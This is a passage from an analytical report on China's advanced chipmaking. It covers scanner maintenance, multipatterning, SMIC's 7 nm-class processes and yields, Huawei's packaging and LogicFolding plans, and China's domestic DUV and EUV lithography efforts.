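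If the tests went well enough to produce a production-ready design by the end of 2027, commercial production might follow two to three years later, as it did with ASML's new machines:

| Step | Imported scanner | Chinese scanner, production-ready by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and start of construction | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Cleanroom ready | September 2028 | September 2028 |
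| Volume production begins | December 2029 | January 2030 to January 2031 |
| First finished AI chips | May 2030 | June 2030 to June 2031 |

The Chinese scanner delays this new fab by one to 13 months if the fab installs early machines and helps to debug them. A more cautious owner would wait until another fab had shown that the scanner worked in volume production. Even if the scanners then arrived immediately, the owner would need 20 months to install machines, raise the yield and make the fab's first chips, which would come between September 2031 and September 2032.

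The date the scanner is ready for production matters far more than any of these choices. By analogy with ASML's history, AI Futures Project estimates that China will have a scanner capable of 7 nm production in 2033 and will use one for commercial production in 2036. On that schedule, the cleanroom would be ready about seven years before the fab could use it for volume production. More testing might bring volume production forward, but faster construction would not. Test wafers have to pass through the fab's other machines, which are also needed to make chips for sale. Where yields are already low, fewer good wafers are available for testing.

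The same arithmetic gives shorter delays for fabs that are further along. An owner with an empty cleanroom and scanners in storage could have finished chips in 20 months. An owner that adds scanners to a production line with a mature process could skip most of the yield work and have extra chips in about 11 months. Machines that China bought before a restriction can therefore keep raising its output for a year or more afterwards.

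### Keeping the machines running

A qualified scanner needs maintenance to stay accurate. In a DUV machine, technicians have to refill the laser's gas and replace its worn electrodes. The lens warms up during exposure and distorts the image slightly. In an immersion scanner, a bubble or a speck of dirt in the water can spoil part of a wafer. Sensors detect many of these changes and software corrects for them, but the corrections rely on regular calibration. When a correction stops working, engineers have to find the cause, and they need spare parts that might be made only by the manufacturer or its suppliers.

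Service and upgrades brought ASML about €8.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 29% of its sales. Some of that was for upgrades that make machines faster, so maintenance accounts for only part of it. Customers also send parts back to ASML for repair. ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories, and it is moving more repairs closer to customers to save time. A fab without ASML's support would have to find new parts and someone else able to repair the old ones.

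Poor maintenance first reduces uptime, the share of hours in which a machine can work. If uptime fell from 90% to 70%, 20 scanners would expose only as many wafers as 15 or 16 well-maintained ones. The loss could be larger in practice, because wafers pile up in front of a broken machine while the machines for later steps stand idle. A fab with spare scanners could make up some of the loss, but a Chinese fab that needs immersion machines for every critical layer is unlikely to have many spares.

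The second effect is on overlay, the alignment between layers. ASML's fastest immersion scanners align layers to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, but the error grows without good calibration. If two printing steps each miss their target by up to 2.5 nm, independently, the error between them will typically stay within about 3.5 nm. If each misses by up to 5 nm, that limit rises to about 7 nm, more than a third of the width of a 20 nm line. A fab that notices the error before etching can strip off the resist and print the layer again, which uses more scanner time. After etching, it can only accept a lower yield. Multipatterning makes both problems worse because it needs more exposures and tighter alignment.

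How quickly a fleet would deteriorate without official support is uncertain. ASML's experience with the PAS 5500, a scanner from the early 1990s, is mixed evidence. Nearly all of these machines are still working, but about ten years ago ASML had to set up a programme to keep them going until at least 2035, because suppliers had stopped supporting some parts, the electronics were obsolete and experienced engineers were retiring. ASML recovered lost documentation, reverse-engineered components and redesigned circuits. So determined engineers can keep old machines running for decades. But ASML had designed the PAS 5500 itself, and that machine is far simpler than an immersion scanner.

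Chinese fabs have been preparing to work without ASML's help in case a proposed US ban on servicing becomes law. Tom's Hardware reports that they use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines in service. Such repairs would probably prevent a sudden stop, and a stock of spare parts would keep the machines running longer. They are less likely to preserve the overlay that 7 nm production requires, since that depends on ASML's software and calibration as much as on parts. A fab could move its worst scanners to coarser layers and keep the best for critical ones, but it would then make fewer advanced chips.

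## How China makes advanced chips without EUV

The finest lines a current immersion scanner can print in one exposure repeat every 76 nm (a half-pitch of 38 nm). In SMIC's newest process, some lines repeat every 32 nm. SMIC makes these finer lines by multipatterning, which takes more time and money and lowers yield. Its transistors are still about half as densely packed as TSMC's best, and Huawei tries to make up the difference with larger packages, larger systems and stacked logic.

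### Making one fine layer from coarse exposures

Suppose a layer needs lines at a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 44 nm. In the simplest form of multipatterning, litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab covers the layer with a hard mask, a tough film that can hold a pattern through several rounds of processing. It prints every second line, at an easier pitch of 88 nm, and etches those lines into the hard mask. Then it strips off the resist, coats the wafer again, prints the missing lines with another photomask and etches those too. A final etch transfers the whole pattern to the layer below.

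The two sets of lines come from separate exposures, so any misalignment between the exposures, called overlay error, changes the gaps between the lines. If the lines and gaps should all be 22 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2.5 nm off target, the gaps alternate between 19.5 and 24.5 nm. Wires that are too close together can short-circuit or disturb each other's signals. More exposures would allow finer lines, but each one adds its own overlay error.

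Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) needs only one exposure to make the lines:

1. The fab prints and etches temporary ridges, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the ridges and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the ridges.
4. It removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls, or spacers, for each ridge.
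5. It etches the layer below, using the spacers as the mask.

The thickness of the film now sets the width of the lines, and a deposition machine can control thickness more precisely than a scanner can align two exposures. Halving a 76 nm pitch gives 38 nm. For anything finer, the fab uses the spacers as a new set of ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4, which gives four lines for every original ridge. This is self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and concluded that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, starting from ridges at 128 nm and ending at 32 nm. (A fin is the thin upright strip of silicon that carries a transistor's current.)

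Self-aligned methods can only make long parallel lines. Circuits need lines that start and stop in particular places, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures, which do depend on overlay. The finest wires in the phone chip are 21.5 to 24 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm. If the edge of a cut is meant to fall in the middle of a gap, it can be off by about 5 nm before the cut damages a neighbouring wire or leaves part of its target behind. An overlay error of 2.5 nm uses half of that margin, leaving the other half for errors in the size of the cut.

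Every extra exposure sends the wafer back through the track, the scanner and the etching machine, and usually through cleaning and inspection as well. Each additional pass adds roughly a day to production, ties up machines that could be processing other wafers, and adds to the risk that dust or misalignment will ruin a die. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that multipatterning significantly lowers yield, slows production and raises costs, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025).

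Chipmakers that can buy EUV machines are moving away from multipatterning. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says some memory makers are replacing it with single EUV exposures because these are cheaper, as reported by James in *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. Fouquet has EUV machines to sell, but the queue for them suggests that customers also find single exposures cheaper.

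### SMIC's processes from N+1 to N+4

SMIC has brought out three generations of its 7 nm process. N+1 chips were on sale by 2022. N+2 followed in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip, and N+3 in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. Huawei has delivered 100 million Kirin chips since 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026), so SMIC can make small chips in volume.

Since node names are only labels, the better comparison is how many transistors fit into a square millimetre:

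| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | Calculated from the change in cell size between N+2 and N+3 |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | STEEL Team's measurements |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | STEEL Team's measurements |
| SMIC N+4 | About 138 | STEEL Team's estimate for a process not yet in production |
| TSMC N3P | About 224 | Epoch AI |

SMIC made N+3 denser than N+2 by shrinking the standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build a circuit. The cell's height fell 9.5%, from 252 to 228 nm, and the spacing of the gates that switch the transistors fell by the same percentage, so each cell takes up 18% less area. Part of the reduction came from finer lines. SMIC also saved space by placing electrical contacts directly above the gates instead of beside them, which TSMC did not do in N6.

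SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than N6, which uses EUV. But N6's finest wires have a pitch of about 40 nm and need only double patterning, while N+3's need quadruple patterning, so SMIC pays more for about the same density.

STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that N+4, the process after N+3, could reach 138 million transistors per mm² if SMIC cut the cell height to 198 nm and the gate spacing to 54 nm. Two more wiring layers would then need pitches of about 35 and 36 nm, below the 38 nm that double patterning can reach, so SMIC would probably have to use quadruple patterning on three wiring layers instead of one. It could relax the pitch of one of these layers, but that would make circuits harder to connect. The researchers expect N+4 to take longer to develop than N+3 did and to leave less room for error.

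Epoch AI thinks N+4 will probably appear in Huawei's Ascend 970 in late 2028. TSMC plans to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by then, which would still be about twice as dense as N+4.

Analysts disagree about whether N+3 counts as 7 nm or 5 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues call it third-generation 7 nm. TechInsights, a rival teardown company, also places it in the 7 nm family, but its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) presents it as a sign of how close SMIC has come to 5 nm. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* puts it somewhere between the two. Epoch AI describes SMIC's processes as "5–7 nm-class".

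N+3 is closer to a 7 nm process than to a 5 nm one. It is 5% denser than N6, an improved 7 nm process, and 18% less dense than the 138 million transistors per square millimetre that STEEL Team and colleagues consider equivalent to TSMC's 5 nm. It is further behind in speed and power use. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than the Kirin 9030's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, although some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

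### Yield, and why Huawei made its dies smaller

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside opinions vary widely. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expects N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because its wires are tightly spaced, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. A forum post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* credits the Washington think tank CSIS with an estimate of about 20% for SMIC's 7 nm yield. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, called SMIC's yields poor but expected them to improve. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, judged that China's scanners could "almost certainly" print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026.

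Die size accounts for much of this disagreement. Since yield is e^(−defect density × die area), the yield of one die gives the defect density, and the defect density gives the yield of any other die. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for an earlier Kirin chip with an area of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². That implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per cm². The same density gives very different results for AI chips:

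| Die | Area | Whole dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | About 460 | 70% | About 320 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | About 143 | 35% | About 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | About 80 | 18% | About 14 |

A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips even if more than four-fifths of its largest dies are defective. If the CSIS yield figure of 20% refers to 665 mm² Ascend dies, it implies 0.24 defects per cm², almost the same density as that implied by the 70% yield assumed for phone chips. SMIC could also produce millions of good dies at a low yield if it starts enough wafers.

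Whether such a yield is viable depends on who is paying, because a government that wants AI chips can accept a much higher cost per die than a phone maker can. One wafer can produce about 320 phone chips, or the logic for seven 910Cs. In 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

The table also shows what Huawei gained by shrinking its dies. Each chip contains two dies, so a wafer supplies enough for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and the 910C at about 0.8 of one. But a wafer of 950 dies still provides about 13 H100-equivalents, compared with fewer than six for a wafer of 910C dies.

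These figures assume the same defect density for both chips. They leave out packaging losses and partly damaged dies that Huawei can still sell. Counting those dies would help the larger die more. The advantage of small dies will shrink as SMIC reduces its defect density. At half the defect density, 0.13 per cm², yields would be 59% for the small die and 42% for the large one. A wafer of small dies would then contain 1.5 times as much working silicon as a wafer of large ones, down from 2.1 times.

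### How many scanners SMIC needs

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. The forum post cites a CSIS figure of only 20,000. Neither estimate includes the fabs that Huawei is building for itself or those of Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry group. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.

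The number of immersion scanners this requires depends on how many times each wafer passes through one. No public count of these passes exists for N+3, but the measured pitches allow an estimate. Engineers number the wiring layers upwards from M0, the finest, and connect them through small holes called vias.

| Pattern | Pitch | Likely method | Assumed immersion exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 32 nm | SAQP and cuts | 3 |
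| Gates | 57 nm | SADP and a cut | 2 |
| Contacts to the transistors | Not measured | Repeated litho-etch | 4 |
| M0 wires | 32.5 nm | SAQP and cuts | 3 |
| M1, M2 and M3 wires | 38, 40 and 44 nm | SADP and cuts | 9 |
| Vias next to these wires | Not measured | Repeated litho-etch | 8 |
| M4 to M6, with their vias | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 6 |
| Total | | | 35 |

Older "dry" scanners, which have no water under the lens, can print the coarser layers above M6. If a fab could print each of the 11 finest patterns with one EUV exposure, it would save 18 of the 35 exposures and about two and a half weeks of processing.

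At 35 exposures, 60,000 wafers a month require 2.1 million exposures. ASML rates its NXT:2050i at 295 wafers an hour, or about 212,000 in a 30-day month. No fab achieves that in practice, because scanners stop for maintenance, run test wafers, repeat bad exposures and wait for other machines. If SMIC gets 60% of the rated speed, each scanner handles about 127,000 wafers a month:

2,100,000 / 127,000 ≈ 17 scanners

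Ten lithography machines would be enough if they ran at full rated speed. SMIC would need 35 if each wafer took 50 exposures and the machines ran at only 40% of their rated speed. Expanding production to 80,000 wafers a month raises the central estimate to 22 machines.

China has far more immersion scanners than SMIC's advanced production needs. Shilov (2026) reports in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* that 270 of the country's 343 immersion scanners can make 7 nm chips. SMIC's advanced production would occupy about 6% of those 270 machines on the central estimate and 13% on the pessimistic one. The fleet also grew quickly. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that as many as 90 DUV scanners reached China in a single year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). SMIC is also testing Chinese-made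 scanners, but they add almost nothing to the total so far.

Fudzilla reports that the newest Chinese production lines use ASML's 2050i and 2100i scanners, many of which arrived before the Dutch government revoked the export licences in September 2024. Patel and colleagues say the older NXT:1980 can also make 7 nm logic, and perhaps finer nodes if subsidies make up for the low throughput and yield. Chinese fabs have been fitting better stages, optics and sensors to their older scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

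The number of scanners therefore does not explain why SMIC's advanced capacity is only 60,000 wafers a month. Most of China's immersion scanners are used to make memory and older types of logic, and moving them would cut that output. Making more 7 nm wafers would also take more etching, deposition and inspection machines, and more engineers who know the process. There is also little reason to expand quickly while memory is scarce. At 25 packages per wafer, 10,000 wafers a month would supply logic for 3 million Ascend 950s a year, twice the total number of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

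A ban on new scanners would therefore do little to limit advanced logic production for some years, because China could reassign machines it already owns. A ban on servicing could do more. CNAS's sources expect China's immersion fleet to deteriorate sharply within a year without ASML's routine maintenance, which the machines typically need every six months. If four-fifths of the 270 capable scanners became useless for fine layers, the remaining 54 could still cover SMIC's advanced production. The spare machines would help much less if the whole fleet gradually lost overlay accuracy, rather than machines failing one by one.

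### Larger packages and larger systems

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects N+4 to raise transistor density by only 20%. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from putting more silicon into each package, through larger dies, more dies or both. If it came entirely from added silicon, the package would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in the 950.

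At the same defect density and die size, a wafer would then supply seven or eight packages instead of 25. Larger packages make each chip more powerful, and data moves faster inside a package than between packages. However, larger packages do not increase the total computing power a wafer supplies. Nvidia is using the same method with better dies. TSMC's largest packages can hold 5.5 times the area of a single exposure in 2026 and should hold 14 times that area in 2028.

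Huawei is closer to Nvidia in connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips through a network that lets them all send data at full speed at once, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72 chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, and a 2027 successor is meant to connect 15,488.

Networks that large cannot give every pair of chips a fast connection. Epoch AI explains that Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Traffic between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte per second in each direction per chip, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive at the other end more slowly.

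Slow links between chips do more harm in some kinds of work than in others. Some AI models consist of many "experts" and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are small enough that slow links do less harm. Other work requires large transfers between distant chips, which leave much of the system idle. How well the work is divided depends on software, and Huawei's is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but went back to Nvidia without completing a training run.

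Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to determine how well a SuperPoD performs. Even a SuperPoD that performed very well would need enough logic, memory and electricity for thousands of chips, so it can make better use of the chips China produces but cannot increase their number.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to stack logic dies vertically over the next decade. Its LogicFolding technology splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, so signals can cross between the dies instead of travelling along the surface of one. The shorter wires carry signals faster and need fewer repeaters, the small circuits that boost a signal along the way. Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, reported in July that a phone chip would be the first product to use the technology. HardverFokusz.hu identifies that chip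 as the Kirin 9050 series and says LogicFolding uses more than 50 million bonds and raises transistor density by 53.5%.

Huawei also reports 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed for the folded phone chip, but Epoch AI points out that the chip cannot achieve both at once. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed to 2.5 GHz at a reduced voltage, and the higher speed at full voltage. Huawei folded only the most critical parts of the chip.

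Huawei's density figures count the transistors in both layers of a folded chip but the area of only one, so they are a poor guide to how finely SMIC can print. The same method would give 460 million transistors per mm² for the MI450X, a 2026 AI chip from the American company AMD. Using the measure for ordinary processes, adjusted for stacking, STEEL Team and colleagues put Huawei's target at 215 million in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. They suggest that the jump in 2031 would require a third layer of logic, some use of EUV or much more aggressive multipatterning. Folding also uses two dies' worth of wafer for each chip, so, like a larger package, it makes a better chip without increasing SMIC's output.

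An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. When a fab bonds two whole wafers together, it cannot match good dies with good dies, so the yields multiply. Two phone dies at 70% yield give 49% good stacks before any bonding failures. Two 400 mm² dies at 35% give 12%, and two 665 mm² dies at 18% give 3%. Bonding individual dies that have already passed a test avoids this loss, but the machine then has to align every die separately. An AI chip is also harder to cool, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking puts one layer of hot logic directly on another. Huawei intends to refine the process on several generations of phone chips before the first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030.

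The connections require hybrid bonding. The fab polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and lets the copper pads on each side join directly. The solder bumps inside HBM stacks are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of a logic circuit. Most of the machines for the job are available to Chinese buyers, according to Epoch AI:

| Job | Main makers | Export-controlled? |
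|---|---|---|
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Holding and aligning thin wafers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |
| Etching channels through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
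| Filling the channels with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

Epoch AI considers the uncontrolled machines sufficient for two layers. The controls begin to matter at three or more layers, when signals and power must pass through vertical metal channels in the middle dies.

Chinese firms also have experience with hybrid bonding. The memory maker YMTC already uses it in its flash storage chips, though memory is much easier to stack than logic because it runs cooler and tolerates more defects. Naura presented a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026. China may also be adding bonding capacity. Its share of revenue at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, but Besi does not report what its customers make with the machines.

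Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic too. Epoch AI calculates that two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm process would hold more than 500 million transistors per mm² of chip area. Two layers of SMIC's N+4 would hold about 275 million. A folded Ascend in 2030 would therefore arrive two years after Feynman with roughly half its transistor density, the same ratio between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips as in 2026.

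## China's own lithography machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML scanners. Chinese companies are trying to replace both main types of scanner. Fabs are testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine, but China's EUV machine is still a prototype that has not made a chip.

### SMEE's first two decades

SMEE began in 2002 as the lead contractor in a state programme to build a dry scanner that used 193 nm light. The programme fell well short of its goal, according to AI Futures Project, and the government started another in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE sold a simpler scanner that used 248 nm light. It brought in about $50 million before SMEE discontinued it for lack of interest.

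In 2011 SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry 193 nm scanner for making 90 nm chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025, but AI Futures Project considers its sales negligible. An anecdote in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* fits AI Futures Project's view better. An executive at a Chinese equipment company saw a SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

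SMEE needed fabs to run real wafers on its scanners so its engineers could find faults. But a fab that could buy from ASML or Nikon had no reason to risk its wafers. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to use them.

SMEE has done better with less demanding machines. It has about 4% of the world market for i-line scanners, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. It also built a business in lithography machines for packaging, which it moved into a new company, AMIES, in 2025. Chinese suppliers accounted for 18% of Chinese fabs' lithography purchases that year, but mostly with packaging machines and scanners for older chips.

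SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, is harder to assess. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had built a 28 nm-class machine, then quickly deleted the post. Tom's Hardware reports that no fab has used one. The rumours revived two years later, when SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with "800" in its model number. That scanner is a 248 nm machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, which is larger than the narrowest gaps between wires in SMIC's N+3 process (about 10 nm). Fabs use 248 nm scanners for much coarser layers, so this machine does not need the accuracy that N+3's finest layers require, but it is the best recent evidence of what SMEE can promise a paying customer.

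### The immersion scanner now on test

Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, founded in 2022, has moved faster. Its parent is SiCarrier, an equipment maker that grew out of Huawei. SMEE and several research institutes have lent Yuliangsheng staff and given it technical help. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm-class immersion scanner in 2025. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to fabs by the end of that year, but neither it nor its customers have confirmed this.

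The Financial Times compared the scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. AI Futures Project compares the prototype with ASML's machines from 2007 and expects the version planned for 2027 to resemble the 1950i. With double patterning, the 1950i could make chips down to the 22 nm node. ASML did not release the NXT:1980Di, which could make 7 nm chips, until 2015. "28 nm-class" therefore describes what the Chinese machine can print in one exposure. It could print finer patterns through multipatterning if its overlay is good enough.

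In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started to manufacture immersion scanners. A day later Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The name comes from a single anonymous source. Public records support part of the account. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion), and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Aishengna has no website and did not respond to questions.

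The planned output is small for "mass production". The roughly five machines planned for 2026 would equal about 4% of ASML's expected output of 130 immersion machines, and the 20 planned for 2027 would equal about 12% of its planned capacity.

Reports disagree about whether the first machines have been delivered. The Information's sources expected them to reach SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT later in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still described five as the plan for the year. Either way, the machines are going to fabs for validation. Potkin's source expects them to need more testing and says they are far from matching ASML's.

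Aishengna has not disclosed the scanner's throughput or overlay, and no fab has published yields from it. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nm. A scanner can pass a short demonstration and still drift out of alignment after a week. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan Chase said that reliability over thousands of wafer runs also matters.

China's early scanners could be useful even if they are mediocre, mainly as a source of experience and as insurance in case China loses access to ASML's scanners or servicing. They would add little capacity. If each machine had the rated speed of ASML's 2007 model, 131 wafers an hour, and averaged 40% of that in practice, it would expose about 38,000 wafers a month. About six of the roughly 35 immersion exposures that an N+3 wafer needs print coarser wiring and its connections, where overlay matters less. If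 China produced 60,000 N+3 wafers a month, nine or ten Chinese scanners could handle those six exposures, which would free about three ASML machines for finer layers, out of a national fleet of 343 immersion scanners.

### Japanese parts and Chinese customers

Most of the new scanner's parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). Delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production in 2026. Nobody has publicly identified the Japanese parts. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* describes the laser and the precision optics as China's weak points.

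Three companies make more than 80% of the 193 nm lasers for scanners: ASML's subsidiary Cymer, Japan's Gigaphoton and the American firm Coherent. The Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, has a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm-class machines, but it is generations behind the laser a 28 nm immersion scanner needs. If Aishengna buys its lasers or optics from Japan, the Japanese government could stop production by banning that one export, no matter how many of the other parts are Chinese.

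Aishengna's customers have better reasons to cooperate than SMEE's had. Since the end of 2025 Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC and CXMT had lost significant yield in trials of various domestic machines but had continued the trials. An engineer at Naura said chipmakers also help local suppliers catch up by sharing the data and settings from their foreign machines.

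The government is also concentrating its effort on fewer projects. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of several leading chip companies called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Combining the Yuliangsheng and SMEE teams puts more engineers on one design but leaves China without a second project if that design fails. Fabs are also still better off buying ASML scanners if they can get them, so they may test the Chinese machines only as much as the government requires.

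### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

China's most advanced known EUV machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters revealed it in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025), relying mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. Its builders finished the prototype in early 2025. At the time of the report, it generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

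The sources are anonymous, but the Chinese response gives their account some support. Asia Times noted that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the report's reliance on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory exists. Earlier claims in Chinese media that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026 received no such support.

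The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, and failed. It then made the prototype many times larger to increase its power. The size matters little in a laboratory but would matter in a fab, where cleanroom space is expensive and long light paths make mirrors harder to keep aligned.

Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others on the second-hand market, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. Two people said it also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from DUV and EUV machines and try to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone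 who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus.

Parts salvaged from scrapped ASML machines let the team test a Chinese light source in a nearly complete machine before Chinese versions of the other parts exist. These salvaged parts cannot supply a production line, because few ASML machines are scrapped and each part can be used only once.

The sources told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired. They worked under false names, and one received a large signing bonus and an identity card in his new name. China's wider recruitment drive for chip experts, launched in 2019, offered bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000).

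Recruiting a few dozen specialists would still leave gaps in the Shenzhen team's knowledge. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source usually "don't know at all" how the optics work. ASML also restricts its own employees' access to EUV knowledge. The team would need experts on every part of the machine and people who know how the parts affect one another.

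### Laser-produced plasma

Chinese researchers are pursuing three ways to make EUV light. The first is laser-produced plasma, which ASML also uses. A laser heats tin droplets until they emit EUV light.

Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a team that generates EUV light with a solid-state laser, which produces its beam in a crystal, instead of the carbon dioxide laser ASML uses. China has a strong solid-state laser industry, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times argues that the choice also avoids patents on carbon dioxide systems. In a paper published in March 2025, the team reported turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% a commercial machine needs. At 3.42%, producing 1,000 W of EUV light before losses at the collector would take a laser of about 29 kW, whereas ASML's design uses 20 kW. The team's laboratory laser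 was about as powerful as one for removing tattoos, so the experiment is good evidence of efficiency but not of output. No public evidence connects Lin to the Shenzhen machine.

Langdao Silex, a start-up that came out of plasma research at Tsinghua University in 2024, displayed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026. The specifications for its FlintNano model list more than 15 W of light output, a 1,000 W laser and over 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes could not verify that this was the model on display (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). The company says 90% of the parts are Chinese.

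Langdao's 15 W figure probably describes light emitted at the plasma, while ASML's figure describes light that enters the scanner. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency of just over 2%, so the plasma would emit about 20 W in all directions. In ASML's 2017 design, only about 22% of the plasma's light remains after losses at the collector and in the gas. With the same losses, 15 W entering the scanner would require 68 W at the plasma, or nearly 7% conversion, which is better than ASML achieves. If the 15 W is instead measured at the plasma, roughly 3 W would enter the scanner.

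A weak EUV source like Langdao's can still be useful for inspecting photomasks. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University compares it with one from Esol, a South Korean maker of inspection equipment. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that Esol had also printed a pattern with its source, but that this meant little for commercial chip production. Langdao is developing a more powerful model, and its staff at the fair expected mass production in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Langdao lists 100 hours for its source, far short of the industry's early target of 30,000 hours.

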